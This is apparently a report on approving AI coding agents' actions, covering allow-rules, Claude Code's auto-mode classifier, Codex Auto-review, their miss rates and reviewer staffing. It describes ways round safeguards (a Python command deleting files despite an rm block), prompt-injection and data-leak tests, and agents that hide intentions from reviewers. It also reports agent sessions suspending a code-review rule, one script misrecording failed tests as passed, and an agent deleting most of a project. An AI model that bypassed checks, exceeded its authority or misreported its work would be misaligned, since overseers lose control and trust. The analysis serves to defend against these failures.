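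Damage can also go unnoticed after it happens. In the reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 68% of agents whose reaction was known carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Among users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The 83% is almost certainly too high for harm in general, since people can't report damage they haven't noticed. Security researchers reported the cases in which users remained unaware, and these typically involved stolen passwords or keys.

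Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to AI. The term describes how an organisation that relaxes a safety rule without consequence starts to treat the relaxed version as normal. The usual example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and had come to regard the damage as acceptable. A team that adds a new allow-rule may not get even that much warning.

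### Why permission to run Python covers everything

An allow-rule in Claude Code is a pattern that the harness compares with the text of a command. A rule for `git log *` covers only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` covers every git command, including those that overwrite the history. A rule for `python3 *` covers any command that starts with `python3`, and the rest of the command can be any program at all:

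`python3 -c "import os; os.remove('orders.csv')"`

If an allow-rule lets an agent run Python without asking, the agent can delete a file with a Python program even if the user has blocked `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. The harness finds no `rm` in the command and runs it. The program can also upload files, start other programs or, if the agent's account has access to the database, delete `orders_2023`. A sandbox can still restrict what the program reaches, but the allow-rule doesn't.

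Rules that look narrow can also cover more than the user intended. `npm test` runs whatever test command the project's configuration file lists, and a coding agent can often edit that file. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's account of configuring Claude Code, gives the example of Google's `gcloud` tool, which can both read logs and change a company's infrastructure. After experimenting with eighty command patterns, the developer recommended allowing all shell commands except a list of dangerous ones. Such a list has the same weakness as the block on `rm`, because a differently worded command can usually do the same damage.

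### How common broad rules are

Anthropic's figures for June 2026 suggest that many users have reached this point:

| Setting or behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad | A further 43% |
| Had ever bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
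| Began with permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had a very broad rule, which is nearly everyone who had written one. In the second, about 24% did. Anthropic also reports growth of about one percentage point a week.

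A separate count fits the lower figure better. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Python rules appeared in 14.5% of the files, Node.js rules in 14.4%, and rules for opening a new shell in 2.6%. Even if no file had more than one of these, together they would cover under a third of the files. But Anthropic's figures count users, and a user with ten projects may have ten files and needs only one broad rule to be counted, so both sets of figures could be correct. UpGuard also found that 22.2% of files allowed `rm`, while 1.1% contained any rule that blocked a command. Developers don't normally publish these files, so the sample may include more hobby projects and careless users than average.

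Some of the 25% of sessions with checks bypassed may run in isolated containers, the only setting in which Anthropic recommends bypassing checks, so not all of them are necessarily reckless. Anthropic published the figures to support making its automated reviewer the default, which gave it a reason to stress how many users avoid manual approval. Still, the figures come from users' actual settings, so they are better evidence of loosening than a survey would be.

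Harness makers can narrow rules that users have already written. UpGuard warned in January that 29% of files allowed `find`, a search tool that can also delete files and run other programs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a general rule for `find` doesn't cover those uses, so Claude Code asks about them. Its automatic mode also suspends the broadest rules until the user leaves that mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

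### What reports of damaged files can show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is the largest collection of evidence on what happens when these protections fail. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 come from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

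Of the 105 reports involving user review, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 an uninformative prompt, so six involved both. The researchers attribute the automatic approvals to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have had to answer in a session. User review was the least common of the three sources of failure. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the harness to 218, and many reports had more than one source.

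Automatic approval featured in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with checks bypassed. Although these percentages are similar, they can't show how much risk automatic approval adds, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, and 83 of them describe a weakness that had not been shown to harm anyone. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost draft. Measuring the risk would require a count of all sessions with and without automatic approval, and of the harm in each. The reports do show that the harm can be severe. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved losses that the user could not fully recover.

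### Neglect or a better form of supervision

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy suggests a more favourable view of users who stop approving each action. Experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, but they interrupted it more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users still do not interrupt more than 90% of turns. A user has no reason to interrupt an agent that is doing the right thing, so this isn't neglect in itself.

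The averages are consistent with both interpretations. Suppose nobody watches the 40% of sessions that run automatically, and users interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9%. Users would produce the same rate if they watched every session equally closely and interrupted 9% of turns. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

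The most experienced users in the study are also unusual. The study covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. These users may supervise agents well, but their habits are a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary office turns off its approval requests.

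Data from Anthropic's staff is stronger evidence that loosening the threshold is justified, because it covers results as well as human involvement. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, and an agent can complete its task while damaging something else.

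Users may also vary how they oversee agents to suit the task. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must do both.

Watching and interrupting is probably better than approving every step when the user is present and can undo the work. These conditions hold for much of what agents do. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API were irreversible, although Claude made that judgment, often without knowing much about the customer's system. Agents could then request approval only for the small share of actions that nobody can undo.

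### Telling tuning from drift

An organisation can tell justified tuning from drift by asking four questions about any change that reduces approval requests. Was it based on measured outcomes? Did someone accountable for the possible harm approve it? Does it expire? Can the organisation reverse it?

A looser threshold has to be judged by the harm it causes, because almost any loosening shortens the queue. A long record of approvals isn't enough to justify one either. UpGuard thinks it makes sense for software to learn from repeated approvals, but warns that the resulting rules can be too broad. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of a real preference. Its survey supports this, since 33.6% of respondents had become less careful about requests over time and 20.6% approved them by default. Checking a sample of the approved actions for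 damage would be better than relying on the approvals themselves.

Accountability matters because the person who benefits from a rule often isn't the one it could harm. A developer waiting for an agent saves time if a rule lets it run Python without approval, but the database's owner bears the loss if a script deletes `orders_2023`. When a developer loosens the settings on a personal project, the developer both benefits and bears the risk, so it is clear who is accountable.

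An expiry date on a loosened threshold makes someone reconsider it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project, which might not have happened if the protection had come back on after the clean-up. As the team with 67 agents would find, a change is not necessarily reversible just because someone can delete the rule.

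Rules that look careful can still fail. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking participants to approve each action or having a model review it. The rules mostly told the software to ask the participants, who then approved most of the actions that went too far.

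### Two changes put to the test

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a mostly acceptable loosening of an approval rule. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that required a colleague's approval before any code entered its main product. On 29 September 2026, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, scripts did the same for individual merges under a recorded emergency change for security repairs. In total, 17 changes were merged without prior approval. Colleagues later approved 13 of them but never approved the other four.

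The suspensions were a badly controlled exception rather than drift. They were brief, and the team reversed them completely. From 3 October the approval rule stayed on, and all 263 later merges into the main product had an approval. The team had no evidence that skipping approval was safe, but an emergency can justify skipping it if someone checks the work afterwards. Accountability was weaker, because agent sessions issued every suspension found in the saved transcripts, using credentials that would have let them suspend the rule at any time. One script also recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they had not.

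A less visible loosening continued after the rule was restored. For 71 of the 263 merges, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent session through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to agents, but kept no record of which. The settings still required a second person, so an auditor who checked only the settings would have found nothing wrong. An organisation therefore needs to ask the four questions about changes in how people answer requests, as well as changes in the rules.

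HiveMQ's advice for unstaffed hours is much worse. In one passage, HiveMQ suggests that overnight, actions in the controlled lane, such as emailing customers, move to the supervised lane, where an unanswered action runs by default. The actions move because nobody is available, not because they are less likely to do harm. Elsewhere on the same page, HiveMQ gives a better criterion, which is to relax approval for high-risk actions only when the agent has a long record that the organisation trusts, and never for critical actions.

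Whoever configures the agent can make the change without consulting the people who would bear the loss. HiveMQ's documented lane settings have no field for working hours or an expiry date, so the looser rule would also apply during the day unless someone changed it back. An administrator could restore the old lane in the morning but could not recall emails that customers had already received.

An acceptable way for a company to loosen approval at night could be to start with one reversible action, such as adjusting the alarm threshold on a single sensor, and check a sample of past adjustments for harm. The plant manager could then allow that action overnight for 30 days, after which the agent would have to ask again unless the manager renewed the permission. For everything else, HiveMQ's other suggestions, such as notifying someone on call, are safer.

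## Automated reviewers in place of people

An organisation whose human reviewers are absent, or no longer read what they approve, can have a model answer the requests instead. This removes the queue, because an automated reviewer works at any hour and for any number of agents. Whether it makes the agents safer depends on how often the model is wrong and how careful the people were.

### One action in Claude Code's auto mode

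Suppose a user running Claude Code in auto mode asks it to tidy a database, and it issues a command to delete `orders_2023`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first checks the command against the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule sends it to the user, and a narrow allow rule normally lets it run. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the project folder other than protected ones such as its own settings. Nearly everything else, including this deletion, goes to the classifier.

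The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. Adding both made the classifier less accurate in Anthropic's tests. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content. The drawback of leaving them out is that the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent has found that no program has read `orders_2023` for 90 days, that finding isn't in the classifier's input.

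The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. The model reasons about the case and decides again only if the first answer is to block. The default rules block production deployments, sending sensitive data outside the organisation, and deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. For example, if a user asks the agent to "tidy the database" without naming a table, the classifier should block the agent from deleting any table it didn't create.

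Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier applies a limit only while the message that set it remains in the transcript. Claude Code condenses long conversations, which can remove that message, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always hold.

After a block, the agent usually learns only which rule applied. As of March, it also got an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action for a retry.

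The classifier also checks any task that the agent hands to a helper agent. The task looks like a user's instruction within the helper's session, so the classifier needs to catch an unauthorised task before the helper starts.

### Repeated blocks with nobody present

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. If the user is away, the prompt stays open. According to Anthropic's release notes, since 6 November 2026 users can choose a setting that refuses the action instead, so that the agent can continue with other work.

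In Anthropic's March version, scripted runs, which have nobody to ask, stopped when they reached the limit. The current version lets the agent continue. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, and in that case stopping the run would waste a night's work. But continuing gives an agent that is attempting something harmful more chances to get past the classifier.

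By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve the most destructive file deletions, such as deleting the home folder, rather than leaving the decision to the classifier. Even in auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody responds. Pressing any key stops the countdown, and the prompt then waits for an answer. After three of these prompts expire, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. This default-deny rule works even if the user was active earlier but has since left, because the countdown tests whether anyone is there when the prompt appears.

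### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) let customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services opt in. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

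On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched. From Claude Code version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this. Scripted runs start in manual mode.

With this change, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. The engineer goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code.

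### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI still makes a person the default reviewer. According to OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions guide, *权限*, desktop app users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person, mostly for actions outside the sandbox. Actions already allowed by the sandbox run without review.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It could therefore find that no program reads `orders_2023`. It is also more exposed to hostile text and to the agent's own account of its actions.

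According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, actions that the reviewer rates low-risk or medium-risk can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy forbids critical-risk actions. The software refuses the action if it can't prepare the review, run it or read the verdict. If the reviewer times out, the action doesn't run either.

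Codex's limit on repeated refusals is three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry still goes to the reviewer, which can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Both companies thus deny requests by default when their automated reviewer fails to answer. This is easier to justify than with human reviewers, because an automated reviewer's failure is usually brief and the agent can try again within minutes.

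### The companies' own error rates

In Anthropic's first published figures, from March, the first stage of the classifier alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

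With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. OpenAI makes a similar choice with its automated code reviewer, arguing that precision matters more for usability than catching every problem. This trade-off is reasonable because so many users have turned off approval requests, but it means that commercial needs partly determine the miss rate.

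*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, which approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users at OpenAI had approved and refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far. Sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The users may have approved requests without reading them, so some of the 0.9% that Auto-review didn't approve may have been correct refusals. The 9.7% of synthetic actions that Auto-review missed can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's figure comes from real cases.

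### Tests with ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 such tasks and found that 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority went ahead. The classifier missed 70% of the excessive actions it did check. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached it, because the agent made the change by editing a project file. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different workload.

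In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products, including Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

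| Product | Agent's model | Reviewer's model | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | Qwen 3.7 Max | 80% | 31% | 20% |

On the original requests, the reviewers did no better than chance at telling forbidden actions from permitted ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones. Verdicts also varied between runs. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

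These figures are weak evidence about ordinary work, because the benchmark's designers made the requests ambiguous on purpose. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor any earlier tool output contained the rule the action broke, so it is hard to call approving them an error of judgment. The results do show that a reviewer can't enforce a limit nobody has stated. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits written into the requests, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action.

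Stating the limits didn't prevent every wrong approval. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. In its reasons, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

### Red-team tests and real sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

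Part of that fall comes from attacks that Anthropic had already studied. On the unseen set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to similar new attacks, though Anthropic points out that it is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. Anthropic doesn't say whether it paid Apollo.

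Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could take over an agent. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. With permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the classifier had very few to stop.

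The test is more informative about Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for some of the difference. Trajectory Labs did not test the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the Claude result. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026). The zero therefore applies to those 72 scenarios, not to attacks in general.

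Anthropic's own analysis of flagged sessions found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It covered only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. "Serious" means at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database.

Percentages of flagged sessions can mislead if the systems flag sessions in one mode more often. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 500 in manual mode and 1,300 in auto mode. About 31 sessions in each mode would then contain serious harm, so the two modes would be equally safe. This is possible because longer unattended runs give the systems more to flag, but Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

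OpenAI's reports of accidental deletions have a similar limitation. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who found that GPT-5.6 most often deleted files unexpectedly when users had given it full access without a sandbox or Auto-review. This is consistent with review helping, but it doesn't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's, and there is no count of how many people used each setting.

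### Objections to automated review

An agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes, because they usually come from the same company, and in Qwen Code they were the same model. If a model wrongly takes "old branches" to include a colleague's work when it acts, it may do so again when it reviews the action. Trębacz and colleagues reply that the agent and the reviewer have different jobs. The agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge one action.

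Giving the agent and the reviewer separate jobs doesn't remove a misunderstanding they share, but the 17% miss rate already includes some of its effect, because Claude models had attempted those 52 actions. Changing the reviewer's model may not help much. When Yang and colleagues had nine models from several companies judge the same actions, miss rates on the original requests ranged from 29% to 87%. The model setup that best separated forbidden from permitted actions still blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

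One classifier also reviews actions for many users, so a flaw in it affects all of them, whereas tired people miss different things. But the company can correct the flaw for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's tests, and there is no equivalent fix for a thousand inattentive reviewers.

A second objection is that the reviewer lacks context. The person who asked for old files to be deleted knows whose files they meant, which is an advantage over any model if the person reads the request. Giving the model more facts doesn't replace this knowledge. In the test with nine models, misses stayed at about 60% when Yang and colleagues added tool outputs and details of each target. Misses fell to 9% once the request stated the limits, and then to 2% when tool outputs were added.

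The best use of a person's knowledge may therefore be to write down the limits before the agent starts. Yang and colleagues took their limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Limits that users write themselves will have gaps, and the study doesn't show how much protection those would give.

People may also trust the reviewer too much. A user who never sees a prompt might assume the software has checked every action, but Claude Code's classifier skips most edits to project files, and Codex's reviewer skips actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or avoid making a request at all.

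The customers in Vorwerck's account are appropriately cautious. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each call by hand. But Anthropic chose these customers, and people who accept a default without thinking are probably less careful. For users who would otherwise bypass all checks, even an automated reviewer they trust too much is an improvement. The users most at risk are those who used to read approval prompts and stopped because the software no longer shows them.

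The last objection concerns accountability. If an automated reviewer approves a harmful deletion, no person decided to allow it, so an investigator has nobody to ask why. Records help with this, although even a full log doesn't settle who should answer for the loss. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews, and OpenAI preserves logs of its own agents' activity. Claude Code usually gives only the name of a rule when it blocks something, which explains much less.

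Kunsman answers that "you're still responsible for what happens". This is fair to someone who chose auto mode and understands its limits, but much less fair to a new employee whose sessions start in auto mode by default. An organisation can settle who is responsible in advance by naming the person who approves the reviewer and its rules, as it should for any allow-rule. That person should also have the authority to turn the reviewer off.

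### The same error rate with more actions

An automated reviewer can stay equally accurate while the harm grows. If agents take $N$ actions a day, a share $h$ of them is harmful, and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones, then

$$\text{harmful actions that run per day} = N \times h \times m$$

Suppose 50 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewer misses 17% of those. The agents attempt five harmful actions a day, and 0.85 get through on average. With 500 agents, 8.5 get through. To bring that back to 0.85, the company would have to cut the miss rate to 1.7%.

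By the same calculation, a company gains less from replacing people if its agents then take more actions. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people missed 86% of the dangerous commands, nearly eight times the 11% that the classifier missed. A company that replaced such reviewers and then let its agents take eight times as many actions would miss about as many dangerous commands as before. If its reviewers had been careful and missed only 20%, a less than twofold increase in actions would cancel the gain.

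Growth of this size is plausible because slow approvals had been limiting how much the agents could do. Two reviewers who together can answer 120 requests an hour can approve at most 120 risky actions an hour, including any harmful ones they miss. An automated reviewer removes both the queue and that limit.

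## Matching review capacity to agent activity

A company that uses human reviewers has to budget their time. If a request is harmful with probability $p$, the reviewer catches a harmful request with probability $r$, and the harmful action would cost $H$, reviewing the request saves $prH$ on average. At 50 dollars an hour, a minute of review costs about 83 cents. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful and the reviewer catches half of those. Reviewing the deletion of `orders_2023`, where a mistake could cost 100,000 dollars, saves 50 dollars on average. Reviewing a clean-up of files that a backup can restore, where a mistake costs 50 dollars, saves 2.5 cents on average, less than a minute of review costs.

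The company can match review capacity to the number of requests by adding reviewers, sending them fewer requests, slowing the agents, making mistakes less harmful, or checking some actions afterwards. The table shows the effect of some of these changes for the 50 agents that send 150 requests an hour, assuming each answer takes one minute.

| Change | Requests per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Mean wait |
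|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 2 | 125% | Grows without limit |
| Add a reviewer | 150 | 3 | 83% | 84 seconds |
| Pause 18 of the agents | 96 | 2 | 80% | 107 seconds |
| Halve the requests | 75 | 2 | 63% | 38 seconds |
| Cut the requests by 84% | 24 | 1 | 40% | 40 seconds |

### Adding reviewers

A third reviewer ends the overload, but half a reviewer's time is then idle on average. A larger team needs proportionally less spare time, because random surges in its workload partly cancel out. Let $R$ be the number of reviewers who could handle the average load if they were never idle. The number needed at any moment varies by roughly $\sqrt{R}$, which leads to the square-root staffing rule used in call centres:

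$$\text{reviewers} \approx R + \beta\sqrt{R}$$

A higher $\beta$ means shorter waits. For the 50 agents, $R$ is 2.5, so three reviewers correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.32. With 500 agents, $R$ is 25, and the same $\beta$ gives 26.6, which rounds up to 27 reviewers. With ten separate teams of three, or 30 people in total, requests would wait 84 seconds on average. A shared team of 27 would cut the average wait to 18 seconds, and a shared team of 26 would cut it to 47 seconds.

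The calculation assumes that any reviewer can answer any request equally well. In a small team, the reviewer may know that the monthly billing job reads `orders_2023`. In a pool that serves 500 agents, the request will probably reach someone who has never heard of the table. That person has to look it up, ask a colleague or guess. If looking things up raises the average answer time from 60 seconds to 72, the load rises to 30 full-time reviewers, and a pool of 30 has no spare time. If the reviewers guess instead, their reviews get worse without the queue getting longer.

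A company can keep some of both advantages by pooling people who share the relevant knowledge, such as everyone who works on databases. It also has to assign each request to one named person, so nobody assumes a colleague will respond.

Adding reviewers shortens the queue much more than it reduces fatigue. With three people, each still answers 400 requests in an eight-hour day, down from 480 when two people work at full capacity. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people who had already seen 50 or more prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. Limiting everyone to 50 requests a day would take 24 reviewers, each reviewing for less than an hour. That makes sense only if reviewing is a small part of another job, such as when the engineers who use the agents share it. The limit of 50 is only a guess, since testers who had seen few prompts also missed most of the dangerous commands.

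### Isolating the agents

A harness can stop asking for approval of actions that can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox in Claude Code where the agent can read files and write to the project folder, but by default has no network access. The operating system enforces these limits, so the agent can run most commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, though it doesn't publish the data behind the figure.

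With the same reduction, the 50 agents would send 24 requests an hour. The company could manage with one reviewer, but it would do better to keep both and let them read more carefully. Two reviewers could spend three minutes on each request and still keep the mean wait under two minutes.

The saving will be smaller for agents that work outside the sandbox. A coding agent can do a lot in one folder, but an agent that tidies a company database needs access to that database. The company could give it a copy to practise on, but someone would still have to approve the changes to the real one.

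Isolation also works when neither a person nor a model is likely to notice the danger. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt that read like routine instructions. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent secret login details to an outside address in 24 of those runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably stop this, because the instructions looked legitimate coming from the user.

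Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Every permitted connection could also let data out. In one case reported to the company, an agent following hidden instructions could send a user's files out through a web address that the product needed to function. The isolation software worked as designed, but its designers had approved the address without considering everything an agent could do there. Anthropic found that well-established isolation tools held up, while a component it had built itself failed. Some business customers also discovered that isolation can hide the agent from their own security software.

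A sandbox loses much of its value if a tired user can approve an exception with one click. Anthropic's Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge technical commands. Its first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and nothing outside the machine could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside because a fault in the virtual machine had made the whole product unusable. The code the agent writes still runs inside.

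### Reviewing plans

Overseers can approve a whole plan instead of answering many separate requests. The harness turns the approved plan into a list of permitted actions and requests approval again only for actions not on the list. Claude Code users push back on plans far more often than on single commands, though often for reasons unrelated to safety.

Whether reviewing plans saves time depends on how long each plan takes to read. Suppose each of the 50 agents spends four hours on a task and would normally send twelve requests in that time. The two reviewers would instead receive 12.5 plans an hour. If each plan takes five minutes to review, and each task still needs two separate approvals for steps outside its plan, the reviewers have about 88 minutes of work an hour and 120 minutes available, a utilisation of 73%. If a plan takes ten minutes, the work rises to 150 minutes an hour, the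 same as for the original requests, so the queue would be no shorter, although the reviewers would understand the tasks better.

Plan review also moves approval to a time when people are available. A reviewer can approve a night's work at four in the afternoon, and the agent has to stop only if it needs to depart from the plan. The harness still has to recheck the important facts before each risky step, because they may change overnight.

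Reviewers can also trust a plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But the agent may misread its own plan, or improvise when it meets an obstacle. Unless the harness enforces the plan, approving it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, and may make the reviewer less watchful.

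### Sorting by reversibility and making mistakes cheaper

Reviewers' time is most valuable when an action can't be undone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, propose letting an automatic policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, low-confidence or new to the system, or that affect someone outside the organisation.

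Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions through its public API were irreversible. If 50 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and only that share needs approval, they would make 400 requests, compared with 1,200 in an eight-hour day at the present rate. Two reviewers could answer the 400 requests with a mean wait of about 13 seconds. A company's own share of irreversible actions could be much higher, particularly if its agents send emails or make payments.

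Sorting actions by reversibility fails when an action is mislabeled. A deletion is reversible only if a working backup still exists when someone notices the mistake. A change to a website's settings takes a second to undo, but the site may have been down for an hour by then. Small reversible actions can also add up. If an agent wrongly edits 5,000 customer records, someone can restore each of them, but finding the wrong ones could take days. The harness should therefore request approval when an agent passes a limit on the number of changes, even if each change is harmless by itself.

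The company can also make more actions reversible. If the agent renames `orders_2023` instead of deleting it, the worst outcome costs about 50 dollars, so a review isn't worth the minute it takes. Similarly, the agent can leave emails in a drafts folder until morning and make database changes on a copy first. These measures take storage and time, and they only postpone some decisions, since somebody eventually has to delete the renamed table. But one person can then review a month's renamed tables together, with a month's evidence that nothing uses them.

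### Slowing the agents down

When agents send more requests than reviewers can answer well, the company can make the agents wait. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, call this problem "oversight saturation" in a report for the Australian government's industry department, which published it in August 2026. They propose setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that limit, the system would have to introduce delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

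A limit of 48 requests an hour for each reviewer would mean pausing 18 of the 50 agents. The lost work would be less than 18 agents' worth, because two reviewers can keep at most 42 agents busy anyway. The main advantage of a fixed limit is that it makes the overload visible. Without one, reviewers can absorb the extra requests by reading less, and nobody has to decide what to do about the overload.

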